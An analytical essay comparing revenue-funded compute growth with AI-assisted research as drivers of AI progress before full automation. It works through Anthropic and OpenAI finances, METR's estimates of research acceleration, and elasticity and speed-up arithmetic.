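# Revenue-funded compute versus AI-accelerated research as drivers of AI progress before full automation

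## The two feedbacks and how to compare them

Artificial intelligence improves because developers train models with more computing power, or "compute", and because they find better methods, which produce a more capable model from the same compute. For most of the field's history, investors, governments and parent companies paid for the machines, and human researchers found the methods. In the 2020s AI models began to contribute to both. Revenue from the models helps pay for chips, and the models write code and run experiments for the people building their successors.

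In the *revenue loop*, better models bring in more money, which buys more compute, which makes better models. In the *research loop*, better models speed up their developer's research, which makes better models. Both loops already run while people still do much of the work. It matters which adds more, because the revenue loop can go no faster than customers pay and factories make chips, while the research loop could in principle speed up inside a single company, on chips it already has, and outsiders might see little of it.

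The research loop is the older idea. *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an overview from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, credits it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good in the 1950s and 1960s. Good wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and he thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He began with a machine already cleverer than its designers, so his argument left out the years in which AI does only part of the designing. It also left out money. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, included both in a formal model of the transition from AI that does some tasks to AI that does nearly all of them. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) name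 Davidson's report as one of two founding works of the economics of the subject, and they combine the research and economic feedbacks in one model. They also argue, contrary to Good, that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find.

### One developer, two routes

Suppose Anthropic's researchers find a way to make its Claude models more reliable on long programming jobs.

The improvement first raises sales, as more software firms sign up and existing customers hand over bigger jobs. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and, by press reports, $16.8 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026), a reading of the company's pre-IPO prospectus. The company spends much of that money on compute. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis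 for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the new chips are used to serve customers, and others to train the next Claude with more compute than the last one had. If that model is better, it sells better. The company also has to order chips well before the sales that will pay for them. Williams notes that it has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to suppliers, which it can recoup only if annual revenue also grows to hundreds of billions.

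Anthropic's own researchers use the same improved Claude. Experiment code that took an engineer a week to write may now take a day. The team tests more ideas, and the few that work help the next model get more out of every chip. None of this requires customers to pay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as putting this process, "closing the loop," at the core of the business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

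The two routes also differ in speed. Forethought's research note *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) puts the main delay in improving software at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model, though some improvements don't need a training run that large. A new chip factory takes years to build. So the revenue loop can move fast while a developer can still outbid others for existing chips, and more slowly after that.

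### While people still do part of the work

*Partial automation* is the period in which AI does some but not all of the tasks in AI research and in the wider economy. The period has no sharp start or end, but Forethought starts it when one percent more AI labour adds a tenth as much to progress as one percent more human labour, and ends it when one percent more AI labour adds nine tenths as much. Forethought acknowledges that these limits are arbitrary and says the period could last anywhere from months to decades.

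Before full automation, the tasks AI cannot do limit how quickly the whole job gets done. Suppose a researcher gives half of her week's work to an AI model and gets it back instantly, perfectly done. The other half still takes her half a week. Her *labour uplift*, the number of times faster she works with AI help than without it, is two, and a better model will not raise it unless it can take over some of the remaining tasks. People remain the scarce input, and a company can add them only as fast as it can hire.

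Once AI can do every research task, that limit disappears. Forethought's note estimates that a few hundred people work on software research at a leading developer, and that full automation could quickly raise this to the equivalent of millions. Revenue can then buy research labour directly, as chips that run AI researchers, and better methods let more AI researchers run on existing chips, so it becomes much harder to say which loop produced a given gain. The research loop then depends on whether doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms when the number of chips is held constant, which is how 80,000 Hours frames the question. The revenue loop changes too, because on the same overview's figures, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it could do the work of a human professional. Which loop adds more in 2026 may therefore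 be a poor guide to which adds more after full automation.

### Compute, methods and capability

A developer uses chips in three ways. *Training compute* trains the final version of a model. *Experiment compute* tests research ideas, most of which never reach a product. *Inference compute* runs finished models, whether for customers or for the developer's own staff. The distinction matters for the revenue loop because a chip used only to serve customers contributes to the next model only through the revenue it brings in. Final training runs don't necessarily use most of a developer's research and development compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its research and development compute for them in 2024.

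Progress in methods is usually measured by *algorithmic efficiency*, which is how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. If matching last year's result now takes a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training compute needed to match its accuracy at predicting text by a factor of 700, or about 2.5-fold a year.

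*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer that trains with four times the compute, using methods three times as efficient, has raised its effective compute twelvefold. This measure expresses gains from more chips and gains from better methods in the same unit, but it assumes that a better method helps equally at every model size, and some methods help mainly in large models.

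An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input: if one percent more experiment compute brings 0.45 percent more progress in methods, the elasticity is 0.45. That figure comes from a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes over from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress in methods ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

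The exponents are the elasticities, so doubling research labour with the same chips multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The rate of progress therefore always rises by a smaller factor than labour does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets both exponents at one half for simplicity, so researchers must work nine times as fast to find better methods three times as fast.

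The *loop strength* is the product of the elasticities around a loop. Suppose one percent more effective compute makes research 0.5 percent faster, and one percent faster research adds 0.4 percent to effective compute. The loop strength is then 0.2, so a one percent gain in effective compute produces a further gain of 0.2 percent. Loop strengths determine whether *self-sustaining acceleration* is possible, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs such as the number of researchers stop growing.

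Effective compute measures what goes into a model. For what comes out, most of the recent literature turns to the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. Each model *m* gets a capability *C*, each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and a computer adjusts all of these until the formula

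score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

fits the known results as closely as possible. Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50 percent on it. Because many models share some tests, the fit can place two models on the same scale even if they never took the same one.

*Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the published scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index is useful here because its formula uses neither dates nor compute, so any link between compute and capability has to come from the data. But a single number can't show how models differ across skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding test than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involves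 images. Customers pay for coding and AI researchers need it done, so a general index could miss part of what drives both loops.

### What it means for a loop to contribute more

A loop's contribution is the growth in capability that actually happened minus the growth that would have happened without that loop. Removing the revenue loop means imagining the developer without the money its models bring in, and removing the research loop means imagining its researchers working without AI help. Any growth that would still have happened is due to other causes, such as human researchers or investors who would have paid for chips regardless of what current models could do.

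Suppose a developer uses money from investors and sales to quadruple its training compute in one year. Investors' money alone would have tripled it. In the same year, its researchers triple algorithmic efficiency with AI help, when they would have doubled it without AI.

| | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Doublings of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | ×4 | ×3 | ×12 | 3.6 |
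| Revenue loop cut | ×3 | ×3 | ×9 | 3.2 |
| Research loop cut | ×4 | ×2 | ×8 | 3.0 |

Compute supplied two of the year's 3.6 doublings. The revenue loop contributed only about 0.4 of a doubling and the research loop about 0.6, so the research loop added more even though most of the progress came from chips. More than 70 percent of the growth came from neither loop. In real cases the loops are harder to separate because experiments need chips. Cutting off the revenue would also slow the search for methods, so the two loops' separate contributions may not add up to their combined effect.

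Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues report, though AI models had hardly any paying customers for most of that time. Some of the growth came from cheaper chips. 80,000 Hours notes that between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. Investors funded Anthropic's early growth. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and its revenue was still only about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

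By 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand, as Mowshowitz observes, which suggests that customers had covered most of its spending. This does not settle how strong the revenue loop is, because $131 billion would pay for more than three years of compute at the third quarter's rate of spending, even with no sales. Some of that money may itself depend on the loop. Whatever investors provided because Claude was selling counts towards the loop, since it would disappear without the sales, but money staked on later and better AI does not. Cunningham and colleagues judge that investors' expectations still finance most of the leading developers' budgets, and say that nobody has credibly estimated how financing responds to capability.

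Fast progress in methods is just as ambiguous. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency as the part of capability growth that growth in training compute does not explain, so the estimate includes the effects of human ideas, better data, more staff and AI help, among other things. The leading developers' staffs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, which would have raised efficiency even without AI help. Epoch AI also finds that the best ECI score began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it came before coding agents were of much use to the people building AI. A new idea from human researchers can evidently change the pace a great deal. Steady progress may also hide a strong research loop if ideas are getting harder to find, because the pace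 would have dropped without AI help.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced the best-known estimate of AI's contribution after studying Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The 80 percent is a share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace rose from one unit to two, AI supplied 0.8 of the two units, or 40 percent of the progress, provided the old pace would have continued without AI.

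METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but Tadepalli argues that experiment compute explains part of it. A company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments, and he argues that once these chips are counted separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Which loop the chips belong to depends on why Anthropic bought them. If it bought them because its researchers suddenly had more ideas worth testing, then removing the research loop would have removed the chips too, and the higher figure for AI's share is closer to correct. If rising revenue would have paid for them anyway, they belong to the revenue loop. Outsiders cannot easily check which it was, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment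 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

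## How revenue buys compute and compute raises capability

In the revenue loop, greater capability raises revenue, revenue increases the compute budget, the budget buys more chips, and the chips raise capability further. The elasticities of these four steps multiply, so a low elasticity at any one step can weaken the whole loop.

### From capability to revenue

Language models earned very little until ordinary people found a use for them. OpenAI had $28 million in revenue in 2022, launched ChatGPT late that year, and reached a rate of $1 billion a year in 2023. You and Bye, who give both figures, suspect that coding agents crossed a similar threshold of usefulness in late 2025, around the release of Claude Opus 4.5. If they are right, revenue jumps when models become good enough for a new kind of work and grows more slowly in between. It is unclear how many such thresholds remain.

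OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. It grew 3.1-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at a rate of 7.5-fold a year in the first part of 2026.

Some of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of total revenue. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, total growth speeds up even if neither company's does. Todd also doubted that Anthropic could keep up its pace once it had no more market share to win, and its growth did slow in the summer. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) cites the company's amended prospectus, which gives third-quarter revenue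 of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarterly growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, which is still more than fourfold a year.

OpenAI's revenue was $3.7 billion in 2024 and $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. Its figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. When a customer buys $100 of AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the whole $100 and lists the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this difference led reporters to put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion, when it was $50 billion by OpenAI's own method. The smaller figure is the better guide for the revenue loop, because a developer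 can't spend the cloud provider's cut on chips.

Revenue can also grow when capability does not. New customers are still discovering models released months ago, and You and Bye expect that sales would keep rising for a while even if progress stopped. Part of any year's growth is therefore a delayed return on older models. A model can also improve without earning more, because competitors' models have improved just as much and customers benefit through lower prices. 80,000 Hours argues that this has mattered little so far, since a handful of leaders sell something clearly better than the cheap models behind them. Anthropic's accounts are roughly consistent with that. Nolan reports that price reductions and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters, when its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Revenue would otherwise have risen by about $6 billion, so the price cuts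 reduced growth by about a tenth.

### From revenue to a compute budget

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, almost 60% of its revenue. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

OpenAI started from a higher level and relies much more on outside capital. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that the company spent $34 billion in 2025 against $13 billion of revenue. About $16 billion of that spending reportedly went to cloud compute. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) reports that Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion, while a presentation the company prepared in July forecast revenue of roughly $36 billion for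 the year.

| | Revenue | Compute spending | All operating spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13bn | $16bn | $34bn |
| OpenAI, 2026, as planned | $36bn | $50bn | – |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17bn | nearly $10bn | $17.5bn |

The share of this compute that customers paid for depends on an accounting convention, because companies pool revenue with outside capital. The simplest convention is to assume that every dollar a company spends contains the same mix of the two. On that assumption, customers paid for 38 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2025, or about $6 billion of the $16 billion, and for 97 percent of Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026. Under OpenAI's 2026 plan, revenue would cover at most 72 percent of the compute bill, even if none of it went to staff or other expenses.

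These shares make the loop look slightly stronger than it is, because revenue has to cover the chips that serve customers before it can pay for any training. The split of a developer's chips between serving and training varies a good deal.

Both companies have also promised to spend far more than they earn. In its July presentation, OpenAI put compute and infrastructure spending at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030, up from the target of around $600 billion it gave investors in February, though the two totals may not cover the same things. It expected revenue to reach $350 billion in 2030, but it still expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in over the five years. Stan adds that partners finance much of the building themselves, so the plan needs more outside capital than the shortfall alone would suggest.

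Anthropic's amended prospectus lists about $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of sales at the third quarter's rate. Anthropic has reason to sign long contracts, since it blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on compute bought under short-term deals, which it said costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year ones. But a multi-year contract fixes spending years ahead based on a revenue forecast. If sales fall short, the chips already ordered will keep arriving for a time, and the company won't have the money for the next generation.

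### When investors' money belongs to the loop

Investors' money is part of the loop only to the extent that it responds to what the models can do. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 is the largest single piece of evidence of how strongly it responds. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received, before fees, about $91.6 billion from the offering and a further $26.0 billion from a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the price was above the company's initial range and valued it at $1.5 trillion. Investors had valued it at $965 billion in May, and at $183 billion when Fortune (2026) ran a cover story on it the previous December. The rise does not look extravagant when compared with the company's revenue.

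| | Valuation | Revenue, annual rate | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $183bn | $9bn | 20 |
| May 2026 | $965bn | $47bn | 21 |
| November 2026 | $1,500bn | $68bn | 22 |

The dates match only loosely, since a valuation can be months older than the revenue beside it, and the last revenue figure is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. Still, investors valued the company at a little over 20 times annual revenue each time. Investment followed sales closely, as one would expect if it were part of the loop. At May's valuation, the shares Anthropic sold in November would have raised only about two thirds as much.

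A provision in the documents filed with Anthropic's prospectus lets Google tie part of its funding for the company to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Broadcom's notes are loans that cover the rent on chips. Interest on them accumulates instead of falling due in cash, so Anthropic gets the chips now and pays for them out of later sales.

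At 20 times sales, most of the price is a bet on models that don't exist yet, and investors could lose their enthusiasm for that bet even if Claude stayed exactly as good as before. The multiple didn't fall when quarterly growth dropped from 144 percent to 47 percent, which also suggests that investors were looking well past current revenue. The suppliers have another motive, since Anthropic will spend some of their $26.0 billion on their chips and data centres. So a good part of the $117.6 billion probably belongs to the loop and a good part does not, but nobody can say how much belongs to each without a credible elasticity of budgets to capability.

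Customers were already covering almost all of Anthropic's operating costs, so the money from the sale will pay for expansion in the near term. Together with the $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit that the company had at the end of September, it covers about 30 percent of the $895.4 billion in commitments. The remaining sum, more than $600 billion, must come from customers or from investors who will want evidence of customer demand first.

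### From budget to chips

A fourfold increase in budget buys four times the computing power only if prices stay the same. For most of the field's history prices fell, by about 30 percent a year on Todd's figures, so the same budget bought more compute each year. In early 2026, however, the cost of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in four months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) traces the tight supply mainly to Anthropic and OpenAI. Their revenue had grown faster than the world's stock of chips, and they used part of it to outbid other buyers, which raised the price. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI, a competitor, up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another, which was more than Anthropic had spent on all its compute in 2025.

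OpenAI and Anthropic could grow so fast because they started small. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its computing power rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 1.7 million, or roughly fourfold a year. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the two companies together used only 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Most of the rest ran Google's and Meta's advertising and recommendation systems, cloud customers' workloads and smaller developers' models, and much of it could have gone to a higher bidder.

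This headroom runs out. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that together have a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their own each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow no faster than the industry makes chips. To keep up fourfold growth, the world's spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has by then begun to speed up the whole economy.

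Compute supply is growing in response to this spending. Broadcom, which makes the TPU chips that Google designs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, partly by shipping 65 percent more chips and partly by shipping more powerful ones. But the world's compute capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while Anthropic's spending quadrupled.

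The revenue loop is therefore stronger for one company than for the field. When Anthropic outbids another developer for a data centre, Anthropic's next model gets more compute and the other developer's gets less. Revenue increases the field's total compute only when it funds chips that would not otherwise exist.

### From chips to capability

More training compute makes a better model, with steeply diminishing returns. Epoch AI's slope is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each *e-fold* of training compute, meaning each multiplication by *e*, or about 2.72. In general,

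gain in ECI points ≈ 6.5 × ln(new training compute ÷ old training compute)

Suppose a developer's last training run cost $1 billion, and that chip prices and methods stay the same. Tripling the compute would add about 7 points (6.5 × ln 3), half of what the best score has been gaining each year.

| Training compute | Cost of the run | Gain over the first model |
|---|---|---|
| ×3 | $3bn | 7 points |
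| ×9 | $9bn | 14 points |
| ×27 | $27bn | 21 points |
| ×81 | $81bn | 29 points |

The first 7 points cost an extra $2 billion and the last 7 an extra $54 billion. Each step adds the same 7 points and triples the bill, so steady gains require a budget that keeps tripling. A developer whose revenue levelled off would still improve, because chips have been getting about 30 percent more powerful per dollar each year, but a fixed budget would yield only 6.5 × ln 1.3, or 1.7 points a year. A 30 percent rise in rental prices, like the one in early 2026, would lower capability by the same 1.7 points.

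By the same formula, if training compute rises in step with total compute spending, Anthropic's fourfold annual growth adds 9 points a year and OpenAI's threefold growth adds 7. Once the headroom is gone and both companies' compute grows only as fast as the world's stock of chips, at 2.6-fold a year, each would gain about 6. The loop would then be a third weaker for Anthropic, but it would still raise capability considerably.

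The best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 9 points from compute leaves about 5 for better methods and everything else. This split is rough, partly because a slope fitted to models of different ages overstates compute's contribution, since newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. Training compute also rises unevenly. Todd suspected that Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, was ahead of trend partly because the company had increased its training compute by an unusually large factor. Such a jump brings later progress forward, and the developer cannot repeat it every few months unless its budget jumps again.

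### The case that this loop has the better evidence

An 80,000 Hours overview holds that the compute feedback loop "has stronger evidence behind it than the algorithmic one". It argues that a developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many models, which can do nearly twice as much paid work. The developer can also train them with twice the compute, so each model is better and earns more. Revenue should therefore more than double. The money then goes into semiconductors, where the overview estimates that each doubling of investment has raised computing power about fivefold. Both halves of the loop thus return more than is put in. As evidence that the loop is already running, the overview cites frontier companies whose compute was growing three- to fourfold a year and whose revenue was growing four- to fivefold. For the algorithmic loop, it cites estimates of past returns to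 research, which could be above or below the level needed for progress to sustain itself.

The figures for 2026 mostly support the argument. Revenue grew faster than the rate given in the overview, price cuts reduced it only slightly, and investors supplied more money roughly in proportion to sales. Chips also became able to generate more revenue. While the world's compute grew 2.6-fold in a year, Epoch AI found that its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

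Revenue growing faster than compute does not show that compute caused the growth. Better methods and the spread of older models also raised revenue in the same years, and outside capital paid for many of the chips. Data from 2025 allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. That year, the two companies' revenue grew 4.7-fold, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold, and the best ECI score was rising by about 14 points a year.

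If better models brought in all the extra revenue, tripling training compute, which supplies half of the 14 points, would have multiplied revenue by the square root of 4.7, or about 2.2. A developer that tripled its compute would then not earn enough to triple it again at the same prices. If customers had instead been waiting for chips, four times the compute would have brought in four times the revenue by itself, and better models would account only for the remaining factor of 1.2. Tripling all the chips would then multiply revenue by 3 × √1.2, or about 3.3, which is more than enough to fund another tripling. If compute per dollar improves by 30 percent in the meantime, tripling compute takes 2.3 times the budget. That still lies between the two results, so whether revenue can fund the next tripling still depends on which assumption is right.

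The second supposition has some support in 2026. Anthropic was paying a premium for short-term compute and renting from a competitor, as companies do when demand exceeds the compute they have. But the shortage should ease as hundreds of billions of dollars of committed capacity arrives. Revenue will then depend more on how good the models are, which is the less favourable case.

The chip industry's record is also weaker evidence than it looks. It covers four decades and every firm that designed or made semiconductors, so it reflects a much wider feedback loop than one developer's revenue. A company that rents chips at rising prices in 2026 gets little of the fivefold return.

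80,000 Hours is right that outsiders can see more of this loop. Sales, chip shipments and purchase commitments appear in public accounts, but there is no comparable record of how AI help affects research inside a company. The loop's existence is therefore better documented, but that doesn't show it is the larger of the two. The overview gives a self-sustaining algorithmic feedback loop a better-than-even chance of starting eventually.

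## How AI assistance speeds up research inside a developer

The gain from AI help shrinks at each step of the research loop. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. On simple assumptions, that increase makes a researcher about 2.8 times as productive. Methods then improve 1.7 times as fast, and AI progress as a whole is only 1.3 times as fast.

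### From faster tasks to faster researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. But researchers also decide what to test, interpret strange results and persuade colleagues to give them chips. Even within programming, GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

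The tasks AI cannot do hold up the rest. Suppose a job takes 40 hours and AI makes 80 percent of it ten times faster. Those 32 hours shrink to 3.2, but the other 8 hours stay as they were, so the job now takes 11.2 hours. That is about 3.6 times faster, not ten. In general,

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ (share AI can't help with + share it can help with ÷ speed-up of that share)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | That share goes 10× faster | 100× faster | Takes no time at all |
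|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 4.8× | 5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 16.8× | 20× |

With AI's help, 71 percent of the time spent on the 40-hour job goes to work AI can't do. Making the AI another ten times faster would raise the speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8. Having it help with half of that work, at the original tenfold speed, would raise the speed-up to 5.3. Labour uplift can therefore stay modest for a long time and then climb quickly as AI takes over the last few kinds of task.

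This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When code becomes cheap, they write more of it, and they may also spend the hours they save on something else. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, allows for this in converting Anthropic's eightfold rise in code into a labour uplift. The simplest version assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that

research output = (code)^0.5 × (everything else)^0.5

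Eight times as much code, with everything else unchanged, then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output.

The estimated uplift depends little on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved most of their time out of coding. To produce eight times as much code in the time left, they would have to code about 23 times as fast, and the hours freed for other work would bring their uplift to 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they will spend almost all their time coding, so coding 4.2 times as fast is enough to explain the same output, and their uplift is 3.07.

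The quality of the code matters more. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1. Researchers also ask AI for tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, not counting any help AI gives outside coding.

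People also use "uplift" to mean different things, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings. An employee who reports a fourfold uplift may mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, but some of those tasks were worth doing only because AI made them quick. Someone else may mean that AI is as good as having four times the staff. Quadrupling the staff helps much less than making the existing staff four times as fast, because new people duplicate each other's efforts and some work can't be divided. Calculations of the research loop require the speed multiplier. Cotra pictures a tenfold uplift as a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside.

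### From faster researchers to better methods

A researcher usually can't tell whether a new training method works without running it. As Tadepalli puts it, labour and compute are each "only as useful as the other allows". If the staff produce ideas four times as fast but the company has no additional chips to test them on, most of the extra ideas have to wait. Extra labour helps less than it would with more chips, but it still helps, because researchers with more time can catch bugs before a run, design smaller tests and drop weak ideas early.

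If labour and experiment compute are equally important, each with an elasticity of 0.5, a fourfold labour uplift makes algorithmic efficiency rise twice as fast, since 4^0.5 = 2. Redwood Research favours a labour elasticity of 0.55, which gives a speedup of about 2.1 times. It also considers elasticities of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give speedups of about 1.5 and 2.6 times.

Some economists expect much smaller gains than any of these figures. They think research needs ideas and experiments in fixed proportions, so faster researchers with the same chips would achieve almost nothing extra. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling of Anthropic's pace, which METR attributed mostly to AI, rules this out, because labour had accelerated and compute had not. That argument would be weaker if, as Tadepalli claims, experiment compute accelerated too.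 Davidson still thinks compute may become a bottleneck later, and attempts to measure how well labour can replace it have been inconclusive.

AI also helps more with some methods than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most where results can be checked quickly and with little compute. A researcher can find out within minutes whether a change makes a finished model run faster, but a new model design may need a large training run before anyone knows if it is better. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a limit, since code that already reaches half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. The result may be what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which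 progress accelerates while the easy gains last and then slows unless AI begins to help with the rest.

### From better methods to faster progress

Faster researchers do not speed up growth in training compute, the other main source of capability. If methods supply half of capability growth and begin to improve twice as fast while compute grows at its old rate, overall progress is 1.5 times as fast.

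| Labour uplift | Speed of progress in methods | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| 4× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 9× | 3× | 2× |
| 16× | 4× | 2.5× |

Running the same arithmetic backwards gives the labour uplift needed for a given acceleration. To double overall progress while training compute grows at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast, because (3 + 1) ÷ 2 = 2. That takes a labour uplift of about nine. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's findings that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and they stress that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Under the assumptions used in this section, methods would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to produce that speedup, which takes a labour uplift of almost six.

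Modest changes in the assumptions move these answers a long way. The next table gives the labour uplift needed to double overall progress.

| Elasticity of progress in methods to labour | If methods supply half of capability growth | If they supply two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39× | 21× |
| 0.5 | 9× | 6× |
| 0.55 | 7× | 5× |
| 0.7 | 5× | 4× |

This may explain a disagreement between Anthropic and Redwood Research in the spring of 2026. When Anthropic described its Mythos Preview model in April, it reported a productivity uplift of about four and estimated that doubling overall progress would require an uplift roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research objected that an uplift of 40 would do far more than double progress, and that about five would be enough. Its figure assumes that the elasticity is 0.55 and that methods supply two thirds of growth. The same formula gives about 40 if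 the elasticity is 0.3 and methods supply half. Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate, so the two organizations may also have measured uplift differently.

### Why a constant uplift wears off

Researchers find the easy improvements first. Chan and colleagues note that fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have needed more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. AI research has also needed growing effort to maintain its pace. In the rough calibration that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithmic efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers and the amount of experiment compute also triple.

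Economists often measure the strength of this effect with a number, *r*. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) defines it as the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. A lower *r* means ideas get harder to find more quickly. Past estimates for software include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought concludes that *r* for AI software is around 1 and possibly a little higher. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

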